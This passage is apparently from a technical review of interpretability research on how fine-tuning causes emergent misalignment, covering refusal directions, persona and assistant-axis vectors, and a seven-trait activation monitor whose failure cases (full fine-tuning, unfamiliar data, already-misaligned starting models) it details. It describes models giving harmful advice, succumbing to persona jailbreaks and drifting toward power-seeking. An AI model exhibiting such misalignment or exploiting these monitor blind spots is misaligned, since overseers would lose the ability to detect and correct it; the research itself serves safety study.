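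That average is not a measure of safety, since a model can lose points by getting worse at multiple-choice questions. The correlation recomputed from only the safety scores that Han and Takahashi publish is still weak, at about −0.2 for the 20 models. But it is −0.83 among the eight small Llama models and +0.8 among the four small Qwen models. The Qwen models whose refusal direction had turned more tended to be safer, though four models are too few to support any trend.

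The Llama correlation is also less impressive than it looks. The three models with the lowest cosines are the base model, which never had the official chat training, and two fine-tunes. All three differ from the official chat model by the same 18.3% in the compared weights, while the other five differ by at most 3.8%. The two fine-tunes therefore probably started from the base model, so their cosines compare two separate courses of post-training and do not measure how far one model drifted. Among the remaining five models, the correlation is about −0.6, which could easily arise by chance.

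The individual models are more informative. Negative numbers in this table mean that a model improved on its official version.

| Model | Cosine | Safety points lost | Average points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi-Coder (Qwen3 1.7B) | 0.97 | 13.5 | 13.8 |
| LeetCoder (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.95 | 13.3 | 8.0 |
| DynaGuard (Qwen3 1.7B) | 0.92 | −0.5 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | 0.71 | −18.5 | 0.9 |
| hh_harmful (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.21 | −3.3 | 17.5 |

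Sushi-Coder and LeetCoder, both fine-tuned for programming, became much less safe even though their refusal directions hardly rotated. Han and Takahashi also cite DynaGuard as combining a high cosine with a large loss, but its loss came from needless refusals and weaker general ability. Qwen3-1.7B-FC, which was trained to use tools, had the largest rotation of any small Qwen model. It became safer but also refused many more harmless requests. A lower cosine can therefore accompany either more or fewer refusals.

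A cosine of 1.00 can be guaranteed in advance if fine-tuning changes only layers after the one where the direction is measured. The makers of one 27-billion-parameter model in the survey trained it to give in to jailbreaks by changing only layers 48 to 63, and the survey measured its direction at layer 28.

### Whether the results conflict

Du and colleagues changed how much the projection moved within one training recipe and found that safety changed with it, while Han and Takahashi compared finished models from many recipes. If fine-tuning can weaken refusal in several ways, stabilising the direction could help in one recipe even though the cosine predicts little across all of them. The constraint experiment is consistent with this, since attack success still rose well above its starting level when the penalty was used without safety data.

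The safety tests also differed. Du and colleagues used some jailbreaks generated separately for each request, while the survey used fixed prompts. The survey also gave every model the same system prompt, which told it to refuse unsafe requests and may have hidden some of the damage. The survey's three AI judges were unanimous on only 22% of the answers used to check their agreement. Scoring errors would tend to weaken any real correlation.

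Where each study measured the direction may matter even more. Du and colleagues found the strongest drift in the deeper layers of their Llama models, but the survey covered only one middle layer, so LeetCoder's direction may have turned further at a depth nobody checked. This explanation fits Sushi-Coder less well, because the middle layers drifted most in the Qwen model that Du and colleagues studied. Han and Takahashi report that a different choice of layer or tokens could change the cosine by about 0.5 for several models, which is more than the range of cosines among their small Qwen models.

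The survey also suggests that a low cosine usually reflects a smaller gap between the average harmful and the average harmless activation. Han and Takahashi measured this gap relative to the official model. In the seven models with cosines below 0.8, it had shrunk to between 10% and 66% of the original, while the other 13 all kept at least 75%. This is the pattern in the (10, 2) example above, where the refusal part shrank and the remaining differences determined the new direction. The cosine doesn't measure the size of the gap, so anyone who reports the cosine should also report the gap.

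The results are therefore compatible, but they justify only limited use of the cosine. Within one training run, a sharp fall in the cosine that exceeds the variation between repeated extractions shows that the model now separates harmful from harmless prompts differently, which is a good reason to test its refusals. A cosine near 1 at a single layer doesn't show that the model is still safe, and neither study supports a threshold below which to consider a model unsafe. The results on drift and on the constraint come from LoRA runs on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The survey covers models of up to 27 billion parameters, but only after their training had ended, and neither study followed the direction through a developer's full post-training.

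## Persona directions and the shift to misaligned characters

A model trained on insecure code can give harmful advice to someone who asked an innocent question. A weaker refusal direction cannot explain this, although it can explain why a model starts to answer dangerous requests. One widely discussed explanation is that training on insecure code changes which character the model plays.

### Selecting a character

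Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out this idea in detail in *The Persona Selection Model*, though they don't claim it is original. To predict text by and about many people, a model must learn to simulate many characters. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, which answers users. Later training examples act as evidence about the Assistant. Training on the answer y to a prompt x makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer.

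In the notation of probability, with c for a character,

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, c) · P(c).

Suppose the model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the Assistant being malicious, and a malicious author is ten times as likely as a decent one to put a security hole in someone's code. Three independent examples would make the odds even, and six would make them 1,000 to 1 in favour of malice. These numbers are illustrative, and gradient descent doesn't literally do this calculation. But the reasoning fits the result of the educational control, since a decent assistant would also write insecure code for a security class. Developers can use the same effect through inoculation prompting, which adds a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts so that the behaviour is weaker evidence of malice.

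The hypothesis also predicts that if a model encodes malice along some direction, training that makes the Assistant more malicious should shift the activations behind its answers along that direction, even on questions unrelated to the training data. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Chen and colleagues' 2025 work on persona vectors found a strong correlation between how far a model shifted along a trait's vector during fine-tuning and how much it then expressed the trait. Even training on mathematics problems with invalid solutions made models more "evil". This work compared models only before and after fine-tuning, but it makes the evil vector an obvious candidate for a detector.

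Marks and colleagues survey other evidence and add no new checkpoint measurements. For example, sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually still work after post-training, which suggests that the model reuses its earlier concepts. They also note that reused representations may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers would mostly find the reused ones, which support the hypothesis. They are unsure how completely the hypothesis explains assistants' behaviour.

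### A general effect of fine-tuning

On a rival reading, which Nadaf calls the accumulation account, fine-tuning changes weights that many tasks share and produces broad misbehaviour as a by-product, without selecting a character. A more sceptical version holds that much of the movement along a "persona" direction would also happen with harmless data. Rao and colleagues, who tracked internal signals through successive phases of training, suggest that the misalignment may partly reflect artefacts of the datasets and the evaluation.

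Some of Nadaf's results support the rival reading. He measured the log-probability that his Qwen model assigned to a fixed set of misaligned answers. Training on bad data from four domains raised it by 128.2 nats (units of natural logarithm), but training on the same amount of benign data raised it by 115.2. A general effect that doesn't depend on bad data therefore accounts for about 90% of the increase. This effect accounts for almost none of the bad behaviour, however, since the judge rated 26.9% of the answers from the model trained on bad data as misaligned, compared with 1.0% from the model trained on benign data.

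In another experiment, Nadaf followed six checkpoints over 375 training steps, measuring the log-probability of misaligned answers minus that of aligned ones. This margin rose on average under both insecure code and its educational control. The first update on insecure code raised the margin more than the control's did in 69% of 75 groups of questions, but the difference was only about 7% of the size of the effect they shared. Comparing a misaligned model only with its starting point cannot show whether a change is specific to the misaligning data, so studies also need a benign fine-tune for comparison.

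### Whether misaligned models share a direction

If training on different kinds of bad behavior leads models to similar characters, separately trained models' representations should shift in similar directions. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) cites Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) for evidence that misaligned models converge on shared linear representations.

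Nadaf tested the prediction on three published fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which other researchers had trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. He compared each with the original model, removed a component common to all three shifts, and measured how well the remaining shifts agreed. The agreement index was 0.90, against 0.11 for matched random adapters. This comparison also covers only the endpoints of training. The random adapters make chance an unlikely explanation, but three adapters trained on good advice would have been a stricter control, since all three fine-tunes were trained to give advice.

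The unmodified model already had a related structure. Nadaf had it write answers in four domains, then ran each answer through it twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Since the answer was the same both times, any difference in the activations over its tokens came from the description. For each domain, he kept the four directions that captured most of this difference. The average overlap between these four-dimensional subspaces was 0.513, where identical subspaces would score 1 and random ones 0.0008.

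He then intervened on the subspace he had saved:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Persona subspace removed throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Random subspace removed throughout fine-tuning | 27.5% |
| Persona subspace added to the untouched model, at the highest usable strength | 45.4% |

This is strong causal evidence that the subspace matters in this model. It is weaker evidence about characters, because the removal also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was trained on, so it may have prevented the narrow lesson itself and not just its spread. Removing the subspace from an already misaligned model eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. Either the finished model expressed the rest in some other way, or the later removal was less effective.

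An informal analysis of six misaligned versions of Llama 3.1 8B argues for several distinct forms of misalignment. It also compares models at the end of training. The steering vectors from two medical fine-tunes had a cosine similarity of 0.85, those from finance and sports fine-tunes 0.75, and those from a profane model and a malicious one 0.41. But the average medical vector and the average of the profane and malicious vectors were 100 degrees apart. One group trained both the profane and malicious models, and others trained the rest, so different training procedures might explain part of the separation. Vectors from the profane and malicious models kept 57–64% of their effect when applied to another group's models, while vectors from that group's models kept 12–15% when applied to the profane and malicious ones.

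The two results partly conflict. Nadaf's medical model moved with the financial and sports models, but in Llama the medical vectors formed their own group. The results come from different models and use different definitions of the vectors. A shared direction for bad advice is plausible, at least in Qwen. The evidence does not cover every kind of misalignment, so a monitor built on the bad-advice direction might miss a model that becomes abusive.

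### The assistant axis

Researchers can measure movement away from the model's normal character instead of movement towards one particular misaligned character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) built a direction for this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

They asked each model to play 275 roles, from consultant and engineer to ghost and pirate. Five system prompts per role and 240 questions gave 1,200 answers for each. A judge sorted the answers by how fully the model took on the role, and averaging activations as for persona vectors gave a vector for each role. They also collected answers from the model as its ordinary self. The assistant axis is

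(mean activation as the default assistant) − (mean of the fully played role vectors).

This resembles a difference in means for a single trait, except that the second group consists of many characters. The axis is also similar to the direction along which the role vectors vary most, with a cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. The default assistant is almost at one end of that direction, near roles such as evaluator and consultant, and fantastical characters are at the other end.

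Steering away from the assistant end made the models more willing to claim a human biography or another identity. Steering towards it reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign the model a persona, which otherwise succeeded 65–89% of the time. The researchers also tried activation capping, which changes an activation only when its projection on the axis v falls below a floor τ:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0).

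If v has length one and the floor is 5, the formula raises a projection of 3 to 5 by adding 2v and leaves a projection above 5 unchanged. Capping at several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without reducing overall scores on four capability tests.

Lu and colleagues tracked projections over the turns of a conversation with the model's weights fixed, so their curves do not show change across checkpoints. Discussions of the model's own nature and conversations with distressed users moved the model away from the assistant end of the axis, while coding kept it close. The position after one turn had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers on the next. The correlation is moderate partly because distance from the assistant does not indicate which character the model has adopted. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant,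 but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon, so an axis of this kind is better suited to detecting an unusual character than to identifying a bad one.

Nadaf's reckless-speaker subspace overlaps with this axis, with an average cosine of 0.565 in his model. He therefore repeated his removal experiment, removing only the part of the subspace orthogonal to the assistant direction. Misalignment still fell to zero, so the effect did not come from disrupting the assistant direction.

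### The map before and after fine-tuning

An informal comparison in 2026 applied both tools to published misaligned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. It recomputed the assistant axis and the vectors for 48 to 200 roles in each model and its original. The two controls were a fine-tune that stayed aligned and one that became incoherent without becoming misaligned. The comparison covered only the endpoints of training, with no intermediate checkpoints.

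Most of the roles' movement came from one shift they shared. This shift also appeared in the aligned control, so it seems to come from narrow fine-tuning in general, as the rival reading predicts. In the misaligned models, however, two roles, the default and the explicitly instructed assistant, often moved further from the assistant end than the typical role did. Within each family, models with more of this extra movement gave more misaligned answers. But each family had only three to five fine-tunes, and only Qwen had enough for a meaningful significance test.

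Steering against the common shift reduced misalignment across the Qwen family more effectively than steering against the assistant's extra movement. It failed in Llama, where the common shift did not line up with the difference between aligned and misaligned activations. The general effect and the misalignment may therefore be hard to separate in some models.

Aneja, Mittal and colleagues compared aligned models with their misaligned fine-tunes in *Intrinsic Guardrails* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), again at the endpoints of fine-tuning. They mapped directions for standard personality traits, such as the Big Five, and for traits such as evil and sycophancy. The relations among these directions were highly stable, and vectors from the original model could still control misalignment in the fine-tuned one.

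Removing the "evil" vector unexpectedly raised misalignment above 40%, while amplifying it reduced misalignment to under 3%. Nadaf found the opposite effect with his reckless-speaker subspace, which raised misalignment when he added it. One possible explanation is that the evil vector in this study mostly encodes recognition of bad conduct, much as the harmfulness direction in chat models is separate from refusal. Nadaf also cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from a persona direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%, perhaps because training compensated for the steering. Researchers should therefore use steering to check whether a vector increases or decreases misalignment before they treat a rising projection onto it as a warning.

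Herbster and colleagues tested an honesty vector from the original Llama 3.3 70B on a version they had fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The fine-tuning had raised the rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%, and two ways of steering with the old vector reduced it to 24.2% and 20.8%. They conclude that the fine-tuning did not rotate the honesty direction, but this endpoint test is too weak to show that. Even if the direction had rotated by 30 degrees, the old steering vector would still have 87% of its length along the new direction.

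### Moving within a stable map

A stable arrangement of characters is compatible with a large change in behaviour. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector t to every role vector, so that r_i becomes r_i + t. The difference between any two roles is then unchanged, because t cancels. The default assistant can move further than the rest. In this invented example, the numbers are projections on a fixed "evil" direction:

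| Character | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor | 1 | 2 |
| Pirate | 5 | 6 |
| Villain | 9 | 10 |
| Default assistant | 0 | 4 |

The villain is still 8 units from the tutor, so an evil direction refitted from those two roles would have a cosine of 1 with the old one. Someone who tracked only that cosine would see no change, although the assistant has moved from below the tutor to a point between the tutor and the pirate. The assistant's frozen projection rises by 4, of which 1 is the shift shared by all the roles and 3 is specific to the assistant. Measuring a few other roles at each checkpoint would let researchers subtract the shared part.

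The assistant axis behaves differently because the default assistant is one of its two ends. If the assistant moves relative to the other characters, a refitted axis can rotate even when those characters have not moved relative to each other. In the informal comparison, the axis rotated about as much in the incoherent control as in the misaligned models, so rotation may indicate damage of any kind.

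The map itself may not be entirely stable. Costa and Vicente propose that misaligning training also erodes a model's ability to keep characters apart, which they call persona-model collapse. They recorded activations at the last token of 1,000 persona prompts in Qwen3-235B, a model with 235 billion parameters, and computed the participation ratio

PR = (Σλ_i)² / Σλ_i²,

where λ_i is the variance along the i-th principal direction. Four equal variances give a ratio of 4, while variances of 7, 1, 1 and 1 give only 1.9. Moving every persona by the same vector leaves the ratio unchanged, so a common shift cannot explain a fall. At the final layer, the ratio in the insecure-code model was 10.5% below the original, a fall about 7 percentage points greater than in the secure-code control. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference between the two fine-tunes was only about half a point, and there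 was one training run of each kind.

The behavioural changes were much larger. When GPT-4o answered a moral questionnaire in the role of 100 different people, the share of answers at the extremes of the scale rose from 19% to 73% after training on insecure code. The share also rose, to 48%, after training on secure code, so some of the effect comes from fine-tuning in general.

The informal comparison found the reverse in its smaller models, where the participation ratio rose after every fine-tune, including the controls. It averaged activations over answers and used different models, so the two results do not directly contradict each other, but neither establishes that misalignment generally collapses or expands the space of characters. Both compare models only before and after fine-tuning. Costa and Vicente suggest measuring the geometry and the behaviour together throughout training, with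 matched benign controls, which would show whether the assistant's position in the space of characters shifts before or after the space itself changes.

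## Monitoring fine-tuning with seven trait directions

Nghiem and colleagues at the University of Maryland measured a model's internal state and its behaviour every ten training steps during fine-tuning, because comparing the model only before and after cannot show whether the two change together. They then built a monitor that uses only the internal measurements to estimate how often a checkpoint would give misaligned answers, and tested it on fine-tuning data they had not used to build it.

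### How the monitor works

The seven traits are honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence. The researchers extracted one difference-in-means direction per trait from the original version of each of their four models (from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families) and kept these directions fixed. Each reading is the change in the average activation's projection onto a trait direction since the start of training, divided by the length of the starting activation. A reading of −0.05 for honesty therefore means that the average activation has moved against the honesty direction by 5% of its original length. Of the 115 measurement prompts, 15 push the model to agree with the user, and the other 100 are technical, ethical, emotional or casual questions, such as whether it is ethical to use AI in hiring.

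Aneja and colleagues found stable relations among trait directions, which is encouraging for this approach but not enough to justify it. If training rotated every direction in the same way, the angles between them would stay the same, but none of the frozen copies would match the current directions.

To learn what the readings imply about behaviour, the researchers also asked each checkpoint 72 standard questions and had GPT-4o grade the answers. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its usable answers were misaligned. With 72 usable answers, four bad ones give 5.6% and five give 6.9%, so near the threshold a single answer can change the label. They chose 6% on the calibration data alone. A threshold of 5% did equally well on a score that favours correct alarms over caught cases, but it missed 16.0% of dangerous checkpoints, compared with 8.4% at 6%. (An earlier version of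 the paper used 5%, and its results differ somewhat.)

The four calibration datasets were insecure code, bad medical advice, answers that comply with harmful requests, and ordinary mathematics problems. The researchers trained each model on each dataset three times with different random seeds, which gave 156 calibration checkpoints per model. The three held-out datasets were risky financial advice, subtle misinformation, and number sequences with sinister associations.

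A random forest, fitted separately for each model, then turns the seven readings into a predicted misalignment rate. The forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree groups the calibration checkpoints using rules such as "honesty has fallen by more than 0.05" and predicts the average rate of the group that the new checkpoint falls into. The monitor raises an alarm when the forest's prediction exceeds 6%. Because every prediction is an average of rates seen in calibration, a forest cannot predict a rate higher than that of the worst checkpoint it was fitted on.

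### One main axis of drift

The researchers first asked whether fine-tuning moves the seven readings independently. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the axis along which a set of points varies most, to the final checkpoints of all 48 calibration runs. A single axis explained 78.6% of the variance. In the earlier version, the main axis explained 65.5%, and harmlessness had the largest weight on it (+0.60), followed by helpfulness (+0.44), power-seeking (−0.42), honesty (+0.31), sycophancy (−0.29), confidence (−0.26) and corrigibility (+0.16). Dangerous training moved models towards the negative end of the axis.

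This could be an artefact of overlapping directions. If two trait directions have a cosine of 0.6 and the activations move at random, with no preferred direction, movement along one trait direction usually shows up in the other, and the main axis explains (1 + 0.6)/2 = 80% of the variance in the two readings. The overlaps in the study were of this order. On average, honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and corrigibility had positive cosines with one another and negative ones with the other three traits, and the largest cosine in any model was 0.66 in absolute value.

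Nghiem and colleagues ran two tests of this explanation. In the first, they "whitened" the readings, multiplying them by G^(−1/2), where G is the table of dot products between the trait directions. This removes the correlation that comes from overlap. In the second, they replaced each run's movement with a random one of the same length, measured it along the original overlapping directions, and repeated this 1,000 times.

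| Model | Share of main axis | Share after whitening | Random movement, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 84.6% | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| Mistral | 94.4% | 90.3% | 66.5% |
| Qwen | 91.9% | 89.0% | 64.0% |
| Gemma | 99.6% | 98.3% | 78.0% |
| All four together | 78.6% | 56.9% | 54.5% |

The relevant comparison is between the first and last columns, because whitening removes the overlap and the random test keeps it. Random movement alone often gives a main axis with more than half the variance, so 78.6% is less remarkable than it sounds, but it is still 24 points above the level random movement would reach one time in 20. Overlap therefore explains a good part of the result, but not all of it.

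The random test may be too easy to pass, however. It draws a separate random movement for each of the 48 runs, but three runs on the same data with different seeds probably end up in similar places. If so, each model contributes closer to four independent movements than twelve, and random movements shared by all three seeds would tend to give a larger main axis. The same concern applies to a third analysis, which used the raw activations instead of the traits. The first five components explained 97–99.5% of the variance, but about four would be enough for four datasets with nearly identical repeats.

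The direction of drift was stable in other respects. In the earlier version, leaving out any one calibration dataset gave an axis with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 to the axis computed from all of them. Raising the LoRA rank from 4 to 128 also barely changed the axis, while the average misalignment rate rose from 7% to 29%. In these short runs, adapter capacity seems to affect how far a model drifts much more than the direction, though the rank test used only one run per setting.

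### Detection on new datasets

The held-out runs produced 468 checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerous. The monitor missed four of these (1.8%) and flagged five of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). Its AUROC was 0.989. In most runs the alarm came at the same checkpoint as the change in behaviour, so the monitor mostly detects changes rather than forecasting them.

The labels are reasonably reliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash regraded the stored answers from the last checkpoint of all 36 held-out runs and gave every one the same "dangerous" or "safe" label as GPT-4o had. The monitor's predictions also agreed with a separate 140-question safety test on 96.4% of checkpoints. Agreement was worst for Qwen, where the monitor missed 21% of the checkpoints that this test marked as dangerous.

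The false positive rate is harder to interpret. Only 12 of the 36 held-out runs stayed safe to the end, and all 12 were trained on number sequences, which hardly changed the models. Those runs accounted for 156 of the 251 safe checkpoints, and the monitor flagged none of them. The other 95 safe checkpoints came from runs that became dangerous at some point. The monitor flagged five of these (5.3%), each before the run first crossed the threshold. An early alarm does little harm when the run later becomes dangerous. But the overall false positive rate is weak evidence of how often the monitor would flag harmless training that changes a model substantially.

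The researchers compared the monitor with simpler signals, each fed into its own regressor. One was the "evil" persona vector, computed using Chen and colleagues' published prompts. Another was activation distance, which measures how far the average activation moved, regardless of direction. The third was a set of seven principal components of the raw activation changes in the calibration runs, a baseline adapted from work by Soligo's group. Soligo also reported in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that misaligned models converge on a shared representation. If they do, the data alone might supply a good set of directions.

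| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Evil persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Seven components of raw drift | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Main axis alone | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Activation distance | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

Training loss did worst, as expected, because it falls during training on both harmless and harmful data. The persona vector was the best single signal for detecting dangerous checkpoints, but it also flagged a quarter of the safe ones. Applying a random forest to it lowered the false alarm rate to 8.4% but raised the miss rate to 14.7%.

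Although the raw components missed 18.4% in the earlier version, they ranked the checkpoints perfectly within every combination of model and dataset. The misses occurred because the regressor predicted rates that were too low to cross the threshold. Some of the trait monitor's advantage over this baseline therefore comes from better calibration, and a developer who could adjust the threshold for each model might remove much of the difference.

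Two further comparisons, both from the earlier version with its 5% threshold, test whether the meaning of the directions matters. The researchers replaced the seven traits with seven stylistic concepts, such as verbosity, formality and humour, extracted in a similar way. The monitor missed 32.7% of dangerous checkpoints with these, instead of 2.2%. With seven random directions, it missed 37.4%. The stylistic comparison is more informative, because seven random directions in a space of about 4,000 dimensions capture almost none of the movement. It is good evidence that directions chosen for their relevance to alignment contain more of the signal than arbitrary concepts do.

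A sparse autoencoder also performed poorly in that version, missing 31–36% depending on the regressor. It had only 256 latents, and the researchers trained it in seconds on a small sample of activations. The failure of such a small autoencoder is only weak evidence against the method in general, since Wang and colleagues had used sparse autoencoders to find a latent that controls emergent misalignment in GPT-4o.

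The choice of regressor matters nearly as much as the choice of directions. In the earlier version, the random forest flagged 2.9% of safe checkpoints, while gradient-boosted trees, a closely related method, flagged 16.7%. Ridge regression, which is linear, missed 18.4% of unsafe checkpoints and flagged 22.9% of safe ones. The forest was not clearly better on the calibration data, and in the later version boosted trees ranked calibration checkpoints slightly better (AUROC 0.916 against 0.889). A developer who used calibration results to pick the regressor might well have chosen a worse monitor.

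### When benign training moves a model just as far

Number sequences are an easy case because training on them hardly moves the models. The researchers tested a harder case with a fourth dataset, of reckless advice about extreme sports, and a matched benign dataset. Training on the benign data also moved the models far along the main axis. Someone monitoring only that axis could have mistaken ordinary fine-tuning for the onset of misalignment, but the two were still distinguishable from the full set of seven readings.

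This is because a position on the main axis is a weighted sum of seven changes, and very different sets of changes can give the same sum. With the weights given above, a fall of 0.30 in the helpfulness reading alone moves a model by 0.44 × 0.30 ≈ 0.13 towards the negative end. A fall of 0.22 in harmlessness alone moves it by the same amount. The forest receives the readings separately, so it can distinguish the two cases. Nghiem and colleagues report two Llama runs, one on insecure code and one on subtle misinformation, that ended equally far along the axis. The first gave 4.0% misaligned answers and the second 29.2%.

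How much this matters depends on the model. Of the 41 dangerous checkpoints that the main axis missed in the held-out test, 35 were from Llama. In Gemma, where the axis explains 99.6% of the variance, the axis alone and the full profile each missed three. The gap between them also changed between versions of the paper; in the earlier version, the axis alone missed only 4.9%. A single reading can do well if it is the right one, since a forest given only the honesty direction missed six dangerous checkpoints. The weakness therefore lies more in adding up the traits with fixed weights than in using one number.

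In longer runs, the advantage of the full profile disappeared. Drift accumulates with training, so even harmless fine-tuning eventually moves a model a long way. For runs of 626 steps on 5,000 examples, the researchers built a separate alarm that used the position on the main axis, the step number and the ratio of the two. They calibrated it on the usual short runs plus one long benign run on customer-service conversations. The alarm had no misses on risky financial advice. On Alpaca, a benign general-instruction dataset, it falsely flagged no checkpoints for Llama or Qwen, 2.8% for Gemma and 20.7% for Mistral.

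When all seven readings replaced the position on the main axis, the alarm flagged 93% of Qwen's safe checkpoints and 33% of Gemma's. With seven numbers and only one example of a long benign run, a classifier can easily learn peculiarities of that run. Mistral's false alarms came instead from its helpfulness reading, which changed about seven times as much as the average of the others. This resembles the helpfulness case in the arithmetic above. Adding a long dangerous run to the calibration data did not help.

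The benign run used for calibration has to be long enough, too. When the researchers swapped the two benign datasets, so that the benign run lasted 626 steps in calibration and 1,680 in the test, the alarm flagged 28% of Llama's safe checkpoints and 41% of Mistral's. It also began to miss dangerous Mistral checkpoints, 21% of them on average.

### Where calibration fails

The monitor's main weakness appears to be recognizing dangerous fine-tuning on data unlike its calibration data. When the researchers left out each calibration dataset in turn and tested on it, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on dangerous and on safe checkpoints) was only 71.7%, compared with 98.1% on the held-out datasets, which were supposed to be harder. Two of those three datasets consist of bad advice or misinformation and resemble the bad medical advice used for calibration. With the medical data left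 out, the monitor missed 85% of the dangerous medical checkpoints in Llama and all of them in Qwen and Gemma.

To examine this, the researchers regrouped eight datasets and removed all three that contain harmful advice from the calibration data. The table shows the share of dangerous-advice checkpoints that the monitor then missed. The number in brackets is how many dangerous checkpoints remained in the calibration data.

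| Calibration data | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful advice | 5.1% (29) | 1.0% (98) | 31.7% (8) | 6.5% (29) |
| No harmful advice or extreme sports | 100% (3) | 1.9% (65) | 100% (0) | 100% (0) |

Only 7.6% were missed overall in the first row, but it is debatable whether this test involves a new category of data. It keeps one of the medical, financial and extreme-sports datasets and removes the other two. The extreme-sports data also consists of reckless recommendations, and in Nadaf's experiments on a larger Qwen model, fine-tuning on any of the three moved the activations in much the same direction.

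In the second row, the monitor was bound to miss every dangerous checkpoint for Qwen and Gemma, because a random forest cannot predict a rate higher than any in its calibration data, and those rates never exceeded 6%. Mistral is more informative because its runs on the remaining datasets, mostly insecure code and harmful compliance, produced 65 dangerous checkpoints, from which the monitor learned to recognise dangerous advice. The calibration data evidently need not closely resemble the deployment data, provided that it contains enough dangerous examples.

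Such examples can be hard to obtain. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested 12 open models with 8 to 671 billion parameters and found that emergent misalignment was far from universal. A developer whose model does not readily develop it would have few dangerous checkpoints for calibrating the monitor, which would then raise no alarm whether or not later training went wrong.

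Monitoring also becomes less accurate when the training method changes. A monitor calibrated on LoRA runs missed about 21.5% of dangerous checkpoints when the researchers fine-tuned all of the weights instead. In the earlier version, where the figure was 14.8%, they traced the misses to how quickly the drift builds up. Under LoRA it builds up over about 60 steps, so its size roughly indicates how far a run has progressed, whereas under full fine-tuning it levelled off by step 10.

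Harmful effects also spread to number sequences, which had been safe under LoRA. At least 80 of the 392 dangerous checkpoints in that test must have come from this dataset, as did most of the monitor's misses. On the other two datasets, the monitor missed no more than about 5% of dangerous checkpoints. Developers often train all the weights, so this limitation is more serious than the modest overall miss rate suggests. The monitor's ability to detect misalignment from preference training remains untested, because training on 5,000 adversarial pairs of answers did not make any of the four models misaligned.

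Results varied widely when the researchers fitted a forest on the four smaller models and applied it to two with 14 billion parameters. It caught every dangerous checkpoint in Phi-4 while flagging 7.4% of the safe ones, but it missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints in Qwen 2.5 14B. Even with a lower threshold chosen in hindsight, it would have missed 38% of them. After the researchers refitted it on Qwen's own calibration runs, it missed nine of the 55, or 16.4%. Ridge regression degraded less, missing 34.5% without refitting. A developer could not have known in advance which outcome to expect, although the researchers note that Phi-4's drift was closer in direction to that of the smaller models.

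Monitoring is also harder when the model is already misaligned at the start, because all the readings are changes from that starting point. In the earlier version, the researchers merged an insecure-code adapter into Mistral, which raised its misalignment rate to about 7%, and then continued training. The existing monitor missed 44% of dangerous checkpoints, though the confidence interval was wide (11% to 81%) because there were only nine runs.

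Refitting the directions and the forest on the new starting model made the monitor flag everything, because that model was already above the danger threshold. With the threshold rate set to 19%, the refitted monitor missed 10% and flagged 15%. At 30% it missed every case, again because of the limit on what a forest can predict. Nghiem and colleagues recommend first checking the starting model with an ordinary behavioural test, then using the monitor only to decide when to run further tests.

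### Different traits matter in different models

The researchers measured how much the monitor depends on each trait by removing that trait and recording how far the AUROC fell on left-out calibration data. Harmlessness mattered most in Llama, honesty in Mistral and helpfulness in Qwen. Gemma's scores were too close to perfect to rank the traits. The rank correlations between pairs of the other three models were 0.00, 0.04 and 0.68. Only sycophancy and power-seeking ranked near the bottom in all three.

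These rankings are probably noisy. Each rests on 12 runs, and when two directions overlap, removing one has little effect because the other still supplies most of the information. Even so, the choice of traits matters in practice. Honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility alone matched the full monitor's four misses and five false alarms. Harmlessness, helpfulness and power-seeking had the best worst-case score across models on the calibration data, but on the held-out data they missed 63 dangerous checkpoints, including every one in Llama. A developer who wants a smaller monitor cannot rely on a trait list that worked for another model, and calibration scores may not reveal that the list is a poor choice. Keeping all seven traits adds almost no computation, because one pass through the prompts supplies every reading.

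The individual readings also can't be used to diagnose which trait has changed. In the earlier version, the researchers correlated the change in each reading with the change in each of seven behaviours across 593 calibration checkpoints. On average, a trait's reading correlated no better with its own behaviour than with the other six (0.27 in both cases, ignoring sign). The harmlessness reading had a correlation of only 0.08 with harmless behaviour, while the helpfulness reading had a correlation of 0.83 with the confidence score. After the researchers statistically removed the main axis, the readings correlated less strongly, on average, with their own behaviours than with the others. A fall in the honesty reading may be a good reason to test a checkpoint, but it doesn't show that the model has become less honest.

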